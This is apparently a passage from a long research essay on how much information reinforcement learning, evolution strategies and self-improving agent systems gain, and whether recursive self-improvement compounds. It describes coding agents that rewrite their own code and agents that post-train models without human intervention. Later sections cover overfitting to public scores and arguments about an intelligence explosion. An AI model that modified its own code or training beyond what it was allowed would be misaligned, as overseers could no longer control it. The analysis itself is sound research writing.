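Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured directly how much information adapters store. They first trained adapters to memorise random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. They then trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once by supervised training and once by GRPO, and both methods reached about 94% accuracy. To measure what each adapter had stored about its 2,000 specific training examples, they compared how well it compressed the answers to those examples with how well it compressed unseen answers, correcting for differences in difficulty. The adapter had stored about 193 bits after supervised training and about 57 after GRPO.

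A second set of training data also contained hidden secrets, such as a random two-digit code, which carries 6.6 bits of information. The model stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes under supervised training and none under GRPO. For a code that appeared 64 times, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, of which at most 10 were correct. It never guessed an eight-digit secret correctly.

GRPO did store information about additions, because the model often produced the right answer and a rewarded attempt reinforces every token in it. Tan and colleagues say the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers that the model does not produce. Their measurements cover one small model and only the information specific to training examples, not everything the model learned about addition.

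### What a bit costs in computing

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the information gained per unit of computing. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can gain at most that much per token at the start of pre-training. Once the model predicts text well, each token provides less new information, and Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

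A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, which yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long software task takes a million tokens, which yields less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the available information per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Generating text also takes longer than reading it, because a model can process many tokens of an existing text at once but must generate new tokens one at a time.

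Ord checks the pre-training figure against rough estimates that GPT-4 has 10¹² weights and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per weight, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But Tan and colleagues found that a small, fully trained model could store only about 4 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could retain about 0.4 bits per token, so Ord's check probably overstates its capacity by a factor of seven or eight. Pre-training's advantage over long reasoning tasks would still be a factor in the thousands or more.

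Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, because a model may not absorb all the available information. He concedes that much of the text on the internet is of little value, while success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. He attributes the achievements of reinforcement learning to its teaching narrow skills in depth, whereas pre-training teaches thousands of subjects at once. He therefore expected fewer unplanned new abilities as companies shifted towards reinforcement learning.

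In another paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. The bit count alone would not explain such poor returns, because a constant penalty, even a 10,000-fold one, increases the computing needed for every gain but does not change the gain from each further tenfold increase in computing. Returns would diminish faster only if the information per token kept falling during training, for example because attempts kept getting longer.

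### Why a few bits can go a long way

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* tries to explain why reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, while ten steps of pre-training achieve almost nothing. It proposes that pre-training supplies many bits about the wrong goal. Most tokens in a text have little to do with whether a task succeeds, so their effects on the weights act as noise, whereas the verdict in reinforcement learning concerns only success.

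Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their tiny adapters. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, the features that lead to success correlate with high rewards, and the irrelevant ones average out. In a single worked example, nothing distinguishes the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method.

The essay also cites as evidence that training a model to reproduce its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, though both use the same attempts and the first gives feedback on every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model produced those tokens itself, so the only new information in them is which attempts passed. The comparison is therefore not between learning from many bits about the world and learning from a few.

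The essay agrees that reinforcement learning gains few bits, and argues that it can therefore make only changes a few bits away from the starting model and could not teach a language from scratch. This would explain why companies increasingly add a stage called mid-training, in which the model reads examples resembling the later tasks, and why older game-playing systems that began with random weights needed so much practice. The author calls the theory speculative.

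### Feedback that carries more

A reward can be finer than pass or fail. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, and a 16-bit number up to 16, although *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes that reward models use only a small part of that range. Finer scores do not guarantee better results. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with one equal to the share of tests a program passed. The graded reward sped up early learning but did not improve final performance. Models trained with the two rewards learned to solve almost the same problems, differing on only 97 training tasks.

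Error messages can show what went wrong. Hübotter and colleagues have a model attempt a programming problem, then give it the resulting error message and have it recompute its predictions for each token of the attempt. Training moves the original model's predictions towards these new ones. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, this raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved form of GRPO. The method reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

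The method helped most on problems where verdicts carry almost no information. On some problems, the model had less than a 3% chance of succeeding once in 64 attempts, so a single verdict carried at most about 0.006 bits. GRPO cannot learn from such problems until it finds a first solution, but error messages provide information before then. The method needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

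Hübotter and colleagues also tested tasks that returned only a score. The model compared its failed attempts with its own successful ones and averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. It received no extra outside feedback, so the gain came from making more of the information in the same scores accessible. GRPO scored higher on a few individual tests.

A stronger model can grade every token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given to each token. To compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, the company

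1. trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps;
2. used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model;
3. found that the copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps.

Computing fell by a factor of 50 to 100, because grading every token also allowed shorter attempts and smaller batches. In another run, the student nearly matched the teacher after 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem. These comparisons leave out the computing used to train the teacher, which had already found the strategy by trial and error. Distillation copies an ability with little computing, but a system meant to surpass every existing model has no such teacher.

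A model may be able to train itself if it has worked solutions. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, one copy of a model receives a verified solution and grades each token written by another copy that receives only the question. This method used tokens four to eight times as efficiently as GRPO on mathematical reasoning. The extra information comes from the solutions, so somebody or something has to produce them first.

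### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies learn from scores alone, without calculating how each weight affected the result. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Have each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most likely next token, and calculate its score.
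3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Change the original weights by a small multiple of the average noise, weighted by these scores, and repeat.

The method therefore moves the model in the direction of the noise added to high-scoring copies and away from the noise added to low-scoring copies. Unlike simple selection, it uses every copy's result.

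The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. It includes results for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement-learning method, and for GRPO with groups of 30.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
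| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods evaluated the same number of training samples. Evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run and used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run.

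The bit count would not have predicted this. If each copy answers 200 questions and receives only its total number of correct answers, that total has 201 possible values and carries at most 7.7 bits, whereas 200 separate verdicts could carry 200 bits. The bit count also doesn't explain the results for the smallest Qwen model. At its initial pass rate of 0.1%, a verdict carries about 0.01 bits, and both reinforcement-learning methods barely improved it. Evolution strategies started from the same model and reached 14.4%, possibly because a change to the weights can make a whole line of reasoning more likely, while reinforcement learning must sample it by chance, token by token.

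The scores also contain nearly all the information that such a run adds to the model. The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, so the original model, the starting seed and the scores are enough to reconstruct the final weights. In a run of 1,000 iterations with 30 copies, scores stored as 16-bit numbers would take 60 kilobytes, even though the run changes billions of weights.

Later comparisons are less one-sided. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds that the two approaches can reach similar accuracy while changing the weights in different ways. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), models trained with evolution strategies on two mathematics datasets were more likely than GRPO models to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while GRPO models did better on the first attempt. Training with one method and then the other combined these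 advantages.

Studies also disagree about side effects. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes taught it to print brief nonsense unless a penalty kept it close to the original model. Evolution strategies never caused this and changed the model's behaviour less. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the method can make models lose earlier abilities.

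Thirty copies is a small population, since earlier work used 10,000 or more for far smaller models. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) found that two copies can be enough for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that already have some ability, provided the scores are not rescaled. With two copies, rescaling turns any difference in score into +1 and −1, so a lead of one lucky answer changes the weights as much as a lead of fifty answers.

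*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that pre-training a model from scratch, by contrast, requires very large populations. Its method, EGGROLL, makes them practical by using noise that takes little memory and computation to store and apply. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that under a simplified model this noise adds only 0.098% to the random error for a layer 4,096 units wide. Their improved version beat the original in 11 of 14 tests at equal running time, with no significant losses, on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

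### Outcomes and calculation

A learner can receive far more information during training than the system as a whole gains. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, each ending in a win, a draw or a loss, which conveys at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The results could therefore give the network up to 70 million bits that it could not predict. Yet if the training is deterministic, the system's algorithmic complexity grows by fewer than 30 bits. Similarly, when a language model practises on stored problems with an answer key, the verdicts on its answers can supply it with hundreds of thousands of bits while the system as a whole remains closed.

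The limit of H(p) bits applies to verdicts, not to what a system works out between them. A single game gave AlphaZero one result, but its searches during the game also gave the network dozens of improved moves to copy. More computation could improve those moves further without more results.

Calculation may not be able to replace laboratory tests. A system that tests one new alloy a day, and learns only whether each sample breaks under a fixed load, gains at most 365 bits a year from those tests, however fast it computes. It can get closer to that maximum by choosing alloys that it expects to have an even chance of breaking. It can also learn more from each test by measuring the load at which the sample breaks. A measurement that distinguishes a thousand equally likely strengths supplies about 10 bits, the most that ten pass-or-fail tests could supply.

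## Do present self-improving systems outpace evolutionary search?

For the same number of evaluations, changes proposed by a language model usually seem to raise a program's score on a fixed task more than random mutations do, though there are few direct comparisons and one went the other way. In most present self-improving systems, a language model proposes a change to a program, an evaluator scores the result, and an archive keeps variants to build on later. Evolutionary search also scores and keeps variants, so the main difference is where the changes come from. A search that gains one bit per test makes faster progress if it chooses its tests well, and a language model can base that choice on what it learned in training as well as on what the scores reveal.

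Suppose a useful change to a program consists of five specific tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. Random choice produces all five about once in 10^25 attempts, so identifying the change takes 83 bits. If a language model proposes the same change in 1% of its attempts, the evaluator needs to supply only 6.6 bits, and the other 76 come from the model's training. Random mutation can close much of this gap when each token helps on its own, because selection can then keep partial successes, as in Chaitin's model of evolving programs. But a partial edit to a program often does nothing or stops the program from running.

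### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this combination to search for better algorithms (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores each new version. The system then runs in cycles of six steps.

1. The archive supplies a parent program, along with some earlier programs as inspiration.
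2. The system writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores, instructions and any background material from the user.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of code and its replacement. A fast model supplies many proposals, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child on easy tests, and continues to harder ones only if the child does well. Evaluating one program can take about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.
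6. The child enters the archive with its scores. The archive preserves variety as well as high scores, so later cycles can return to older ideas.

FunSearch, a predecessor from 2023 that used small models, needed millions of proposals for a problem. AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods through 15 successive mutations. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In one case, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the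 previous record.

Google also applied the system to its own computing, with these results:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.
- A matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A routine for attention, the central operation in language models, became 32% faster.
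- A circuit in a forthcoming AI chip lost some unnecessary bits, although other design software independently found the same saving.

The faster training routine completes a loop because Gemini proposed the change and later versions of Gemini benefit from it. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work on such routines, though Novikov and colleagues say the expert work took months. They call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own development "moderate" and say each feedback loop takes months. If every loop cut the remaining training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 loops.

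Only some of these searches are closed. The matrix multiplication search could run on a sealed computer, because its evaluator needs only the definition of a matrix product. The search for a faster training routine used outside information, because it measured running times on real chips.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system and found that the archive and the quality of the model both affect results. When the model always received the original program instead of earlier successes from the archive, results were worse on both problems they tested. On the matrix problem, results were also worse when a single small model made all the proposals.

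### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, was an early step towards self-application, introduced by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2023. It used a language model to write improved programs and revised the program that did the improving based on how good the results were.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that lets it use tools and work through a task. The researchers started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files, then ran 80 iterations of the following loop.

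1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well, it attempts more, up to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

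On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, required significant model fees. It produced two agents at a time, and each took about eight hours.

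The language model's weights stayed fixed while the share of tasks solved rose by a factor of 2.5 over 80 rewrites. If the run had been closed, the logarithmic bound would have limited the algorithmic complexity added by those rewrites to about 12 bits, plus a constant.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a 50-task subset.

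| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the agent with the top score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best test of whether the agents got better at improving themselves is the version in which the starting agent makes all the modifications. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. Only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Self-modification therefore apparently accounted for a substantial part of the full system's gain, but less than half.

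These scores are noisy. A result near 50% on 200 tasks is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and reporting the best of many agents favours lucky ones. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the subset used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Repeated runs make the Polyglot evidence firmer. Over three runs, the full system averaged 40.7% on the subset (standard deviation 2.3 points), well above the 28.0% it reached without self-modification.

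The improvements partly carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The newer model greatly improved the evolved agent's score but not the starting agent's. On Polyglot, however, an agent evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini did only slightly better than the starting agent when both ran on other models. It scored 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of its advantage may have been specific to o3-mini.

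### A good agent may be a poor ancestor

The archive mattered even more than self-modification. It keeps one bad change from handicapping every later agent, and it lets the system develop an agent whose score has temporarily fallen. Such drops occurred twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56.

Always modifying the top-scoring agent also worked less well than spreading the effort across agents. One possible reason is that a high-scoring agent may not have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, accounts for this by guiding its search with a "clade-level" measure, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so the measure reflects what an agent's whole line achieves.

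The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are consistent with the idea that an agent's score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform, but they do not prove it. A search that always starts from the top scorer also loses variety, which could explain its weaker results even if scores predicted descendants' performance fairly well. If scores do predict it poorly, each evaluation gives less information about which agent to modify next than about which agent to use.

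### Training a 30-billion-parameter model

By 2026, agents were changing model weights as well as the code around a model. They did this through *post-training*, the stages after a model has learned from general text. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) describes a system that post-trains models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The system beat every other autonomous system in the comparison on all four starting models. On code generation, the smallest model came close to the 68.9% scored by its developers' own post-trained version.

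*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project from Amazon, in which agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public competition on logical puzzles. The campaign ran for four rounds over several weeks, and no human intervened between the initial setup and the final submission.

1. Eight identical agents each received a fresh copy of the same human-written training code.
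2. One agent ran the code as a baseline. Each of the others explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data.
3. The agents trained models, fixed errors and recorded their results.
4. Another agent summarised the results and looked up the scores on the competition's public leaderboard.
5. A supervising agent rewrote the search policy, the written plan for the next round. It could not alter its own basic instructions.

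The internal score in this table comes from the system's own tests.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final 0.86 ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, and the best human entry had 0.87.

In the third round, the internal score stopped predicting the leaderboard score. The agents had concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model seemed weakest, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the agents then gave those puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The supervising agent therefore stopped asking for higher internal scores and instead asked for changes that might raise the leaderboard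 score while lowering the internal one, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. The fourth round produced the best result.

Shi and colleagues present this reversal as a discovery about how to conduct the search. The system did correct its use of an evaluator, but people had already written fixed instructions telling the supervising agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agents still had to find out which puzzles were misleading and what to do about them.

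The leaderboard also makes this an open system, because its scores carry information about hidden test questions that no internal calculation could reveal. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so each one supplies at most 6.7 bits. Repeated use of the same leaderboard weakens the final result somewhat, since the agents may have adapted to its questions. A difference of 0.01 could also be chance. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the campaign only once, with one starting model and one benchmark. They have since run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but without human results for comparison.

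The project is less recursive than its name suggests, because only the written policy passed from round to round. A winning training recipe never replaced the starting code, and the newly trained model never took over the research. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, but uncontrolled differences accumulated until they could no longer tell which changes had helped.

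### Model proposals against random mutations

Unlike these projects, *EvoMO-SR* (2026) tests replacing the language model with random changes, in a system that searches for formulas that fit data. The language model refines existing formulas while trying to keep their useful terms. In the comparison, a standard genetic programming operator replaced a randomly chosen part of a formula with a random new part. Over five runs on two oscillator datasets, the language model produced more accurate formulas. Oscillators are a textbook subject, so the model probably started with a good idea of which terms to try.

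A genetic algorithm did better in a search for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect data in a quantum computer. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) first compares the total number of units of protected data the codes could hold across eight code layouts.

| Method | Total capacity | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 299 | 80,000 |
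| Search guided by a language model | 704 | 213,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,037 | 14,000 |

The genetic algorithm achieved 47% more than the language model with about a fifteenth of the evaluations. Both described codes in the same way, so the description does not explain the genetic algorithm's advantage.

On a second measure, which also counts how many errors a code can withstand, the language model found better codes. But the genetic algorithm had received no feedback about error protection, while the language model's feedback overestimated it. Neither result is a fair comparison at equal numbers of evaluations. Even so, the capacity result shows that a language model's knowledge does not always help more than a well-designed random search. That knowledge may help less in a narrow mathematical space than in ordinary programming, where most random changes break the program.

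Counting evaluations also ignores the computation needed to propose each candidate. A random mutation takes almost none, while a language model may perform trillions of arithmetic operations to write one proposal. Random mutation can therefore use less computation overall when candidates are quick to test, even if it needs many more tests. When each test is a training run that lasts hours or weeks, a good proposal saves far more computation than it takes to write.

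### A better model or a better search?

Two systems that use language models can differ in the model, the search procedure or both. To compare search procedures alone, Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, gave several of them the same 30-billion-parameter model and 750 evaluations, with three runs each. One task was to order database transactions to minimize interference between them. Tanveer's procedure, LEVI, scored 67.6, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and 54.4 for GEPA. LEVI passed the final scores of both within its first 100 evaluations.

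Most of LEVI's advantage came from starting with varied programs. Before the main search, it asks a language model for several programs that work in different ways, and keeps even the weak ones. Removing this step lowered the score on the transaction task from 68.3 to 62.8 in a separate set of runs. On another task, running jobs on cheap cloud machines that may be withdrawn at any moment, the score dropped from 50.2 to 42.3, and the search made little progress after the first 100 evaluations.

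Tanveer then varied the models and allowed 50 cents of model use per run. LEVI normally sends about 90% of its requests to the small model and occasionally asks a larger one for new approaches. On the transaction task, the small model alone scored 67.4, slightly better than the mixture's 64.7, because small refinements of a single approach were enough. On a task that spreads work evenly across chips, the small model alone stopped at 57.2, while the mixture reached 63.9 by finding kinds of program that the small model never produced. On the cloud task, the two scored similarly.

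LEVI also beat the best published results on six of seven tasks, at a cost of $4.50 to $12.50 per task instead of $15 to $30. The published runs used stronger models, including GPT-5. Because the runs differed in model, procedure and budget, these comparisons are weaker evidence than the runs with the same model. Similarly, the system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) used openly available models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

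A better search procedure can therefore make up for a weaker model, as long as that model can produce the necessary ideas. Tanveer adds that LEVI saves money by making more proposals of lower quality, which is a poor tradeoff when each evaluation takes hours.

### How the searches spend their effort

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined how 121 search runs reached their final scores. Each run had 100 iterations, and together they covered four search procedures, five language models and 16 tasks. The researchers found a pattern they call "jackpot-then-flat", in which a few changes produced most of the gains and most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. That program was typically only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming.

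The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Random mutation would almost never restore a whole deleted line, so this waste comes from the model's tendency to return to the same ideas.

Much of the progress late in the mathematics runs came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this equalled or beat the best score from the full run. In one case, the tuned program scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run. An ordinary optimiser can therefore outpace the language model once the program has a good structure. Structural changes were more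 likely to help than the average edit, but the model proposed numerical adjustments more often.

Some gains came from overfitting. The competitive programming tasks had a public score, which guided the search, and a held-out private score. Judged by the private score, two of the four search procedures overfit on at least 30% of the problems tested. On one problem, a procedure gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

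### Is recursive self-improvement an evolutionary algorithm?

Mahoney concludes that RSI "is an evolutionary algorithm", which accurately describes the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each new agent inherits code from an earlier one, with changes, and test results determine which agents survive. AlphaEvolve and LEVI apply the same process to other programs.

The statement is misleading if it suggests that such systems must be as slow as evolution by random mutation. Mahoney himself allowed for "intelligent" changes, like a programmer's, as well as random ones. A language model's changes are still uncertain enough to need testing, but they draw on what the model learned from millions of earlier programs, whereas biological mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs.

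The statement is also too broad. AlphaZero improved a single network without keeping a population of variants, and a Gödel machine would rely on proof. A-Evolve-Training tests variants but passes on written conclusions rather than a winning model. Mahoney would not count many of these systems as RSI, because their agents do not choose their own fitness function. Researchers chose the benchmark for the Darwin Gödel Machine and the competition for A-Evolve-Training.

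### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if each improvement makes the next one larger, quicker or require fewer resources. For this to happen, a system must improve whatever produces its improvements, but present systems leave much of it unchanged.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The target program, some prompts | Model weights during a search, scoring function, goal |
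| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | Model weights, benchmark, archive rules, goal |
| A-Evolve-Training | The trained model's weights, training recipes, search policy | Starting code, basic instructions, leaderboard, goal |
| LEVI | The target program | Model weights, scoring function, search procedure, goal |

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the best evidence of compounding, since its agents achieved more when they could also improve the code that made the modifications. Without self-modification, progress soon tapered off. But the run lasted only 80 iterations, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would continue to improve. They also expect the frozen language model to limit the gains from better tools. The agents also could not change the archive rules or the method of choosing parents.

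In A-Evolve-Training, the leaderboard score rose by two points in each of the first two rounds and by one point in each of the last two. This looks like levelling off, although scores near the top of a scale are hard to raise. The four rounds removed about 10%, 11%, 6% and 7% of the remaining errors. Four rounds are too few to establish a trend, and there was little reason to expect gains to compound, because the agents doing the research did not improve between rounds.

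AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini can compound in principle, because a training run that uses less computing leaves more for the next model. So far, the published reduction in training time is 1%. Novikov and colleagues suggest a stronger route, training the next Gemini to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. The improved model could then propose better changes from the start.

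A fixed evaluator makes progress easy to measure but also limits it. Once a system gets a perfect score on SWE-bench, for example, the benchmark can't select for further improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement", and finds that nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers study this kind. Open-ended recursive self-improvement would also change the standard. A-Evolve-Training took a small step in that direction when it stopped relying on its internal score, but this was safe only because the leaderboard still measured what its designers wanted.

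## Which practical limits set the speed of self-improvement?

Current self-improving systems gain a modest amount per cycle, so their progress over a year depends largely on how many cycles they complete. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks for 80 rewrites, and an AlphaEvolve result takes months to benefit the next version of Gemini. Writing a proposed change is usually quicker than testing it, which requires training or running the new version.

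### Experiments as a source of information

A typical experiment in AI research changes one thing about a model or its training and measures the effect. If the code, data and random seed are fixed, they already determine the result, so the experiment adds almost no algorithmic complexity. Researchers still learn from running it, because nobody can work out the result much faster another way. "Information" here therefore means accessible information, that is, results researchers could not have calculated in the time they had.

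Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, and each experiment uses 100 of them for a week and shows only whether a change helped. The laboratory then gets 100 results a week. If one proposed change in 20 helps, each result carries 0.29 bits on average, for a total of 29 bits a week. Hiring ten times as many researchers of the same ability would produce more proposals but no more results. Better researchers might choose changes with an even chance of helping, which would raise the total to 100 bits a week and the number of useful changes from 5 a week to 50. To gain more than 100 bits a week, the laboratory would need more chips, smaller experiments, or measurements that show more than whether a change helped.

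Waiting time is a separate limit. If each experiment takes a week and builds on the result of the one before, a laboratory completes 52 experiments a year, even with unlimited chips.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might progress from human-level ability to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial researchers would face the same limits however fast they think. They expect experiments to keep getting larger. Some experiments also depend on the physical world, where chemical reactions take time and engineers must manufacture a new chip before testing it. Simulation helps only partly, since nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely over long periods.

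The same report describes a possible "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that this model could derive general relativity. However, the model might fail because it lacks evidence rather than because it can't form new concepts, since people also needed two centuries of new measurements to develop the theory. If new concepts require such measurements, self-improvement in those areas can go no faster than experimental science.

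### What a system cannot improve alone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system's intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = O / R,

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If O rises in proportion to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But R may also rise, for example because the system makes the easiest improvements first. If R rises in proportion to I as well, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

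*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses this formula to argue against an intelligence explosion. It considers one essential ability, prediction, in a system that starts with some expectations and updates them as evidence arrives. The system could improve in four ways.

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but no more accurately than the exact answer.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
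- It could start from better expectations. By definition, however, these are what the system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose better ones.
- It could use better data. Benthall sees no fixed limit to this, but the system has to interact with the world to get the data.

He concludes that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that how easily it can get them depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. The point about data agrees with the data-processing inequality. The point about hardware is also right, because a program can't manufacture faster chips by rewriting its own code.

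Benthall overstates the barriers to improvement through better algorithms when he calls them prohibitive. Further improvement becomes impossible only once an algorithm is perfect, and real systems are far from perfect because exact updating over a realistic range of hypotheses would take far more computing power than anyone has. AlphaZero reached superhuman play on a fixed set of chips without any outside data. Benthall himself says his argument is not decisive. How quickly data and hardware become harder to get is an empirical question.

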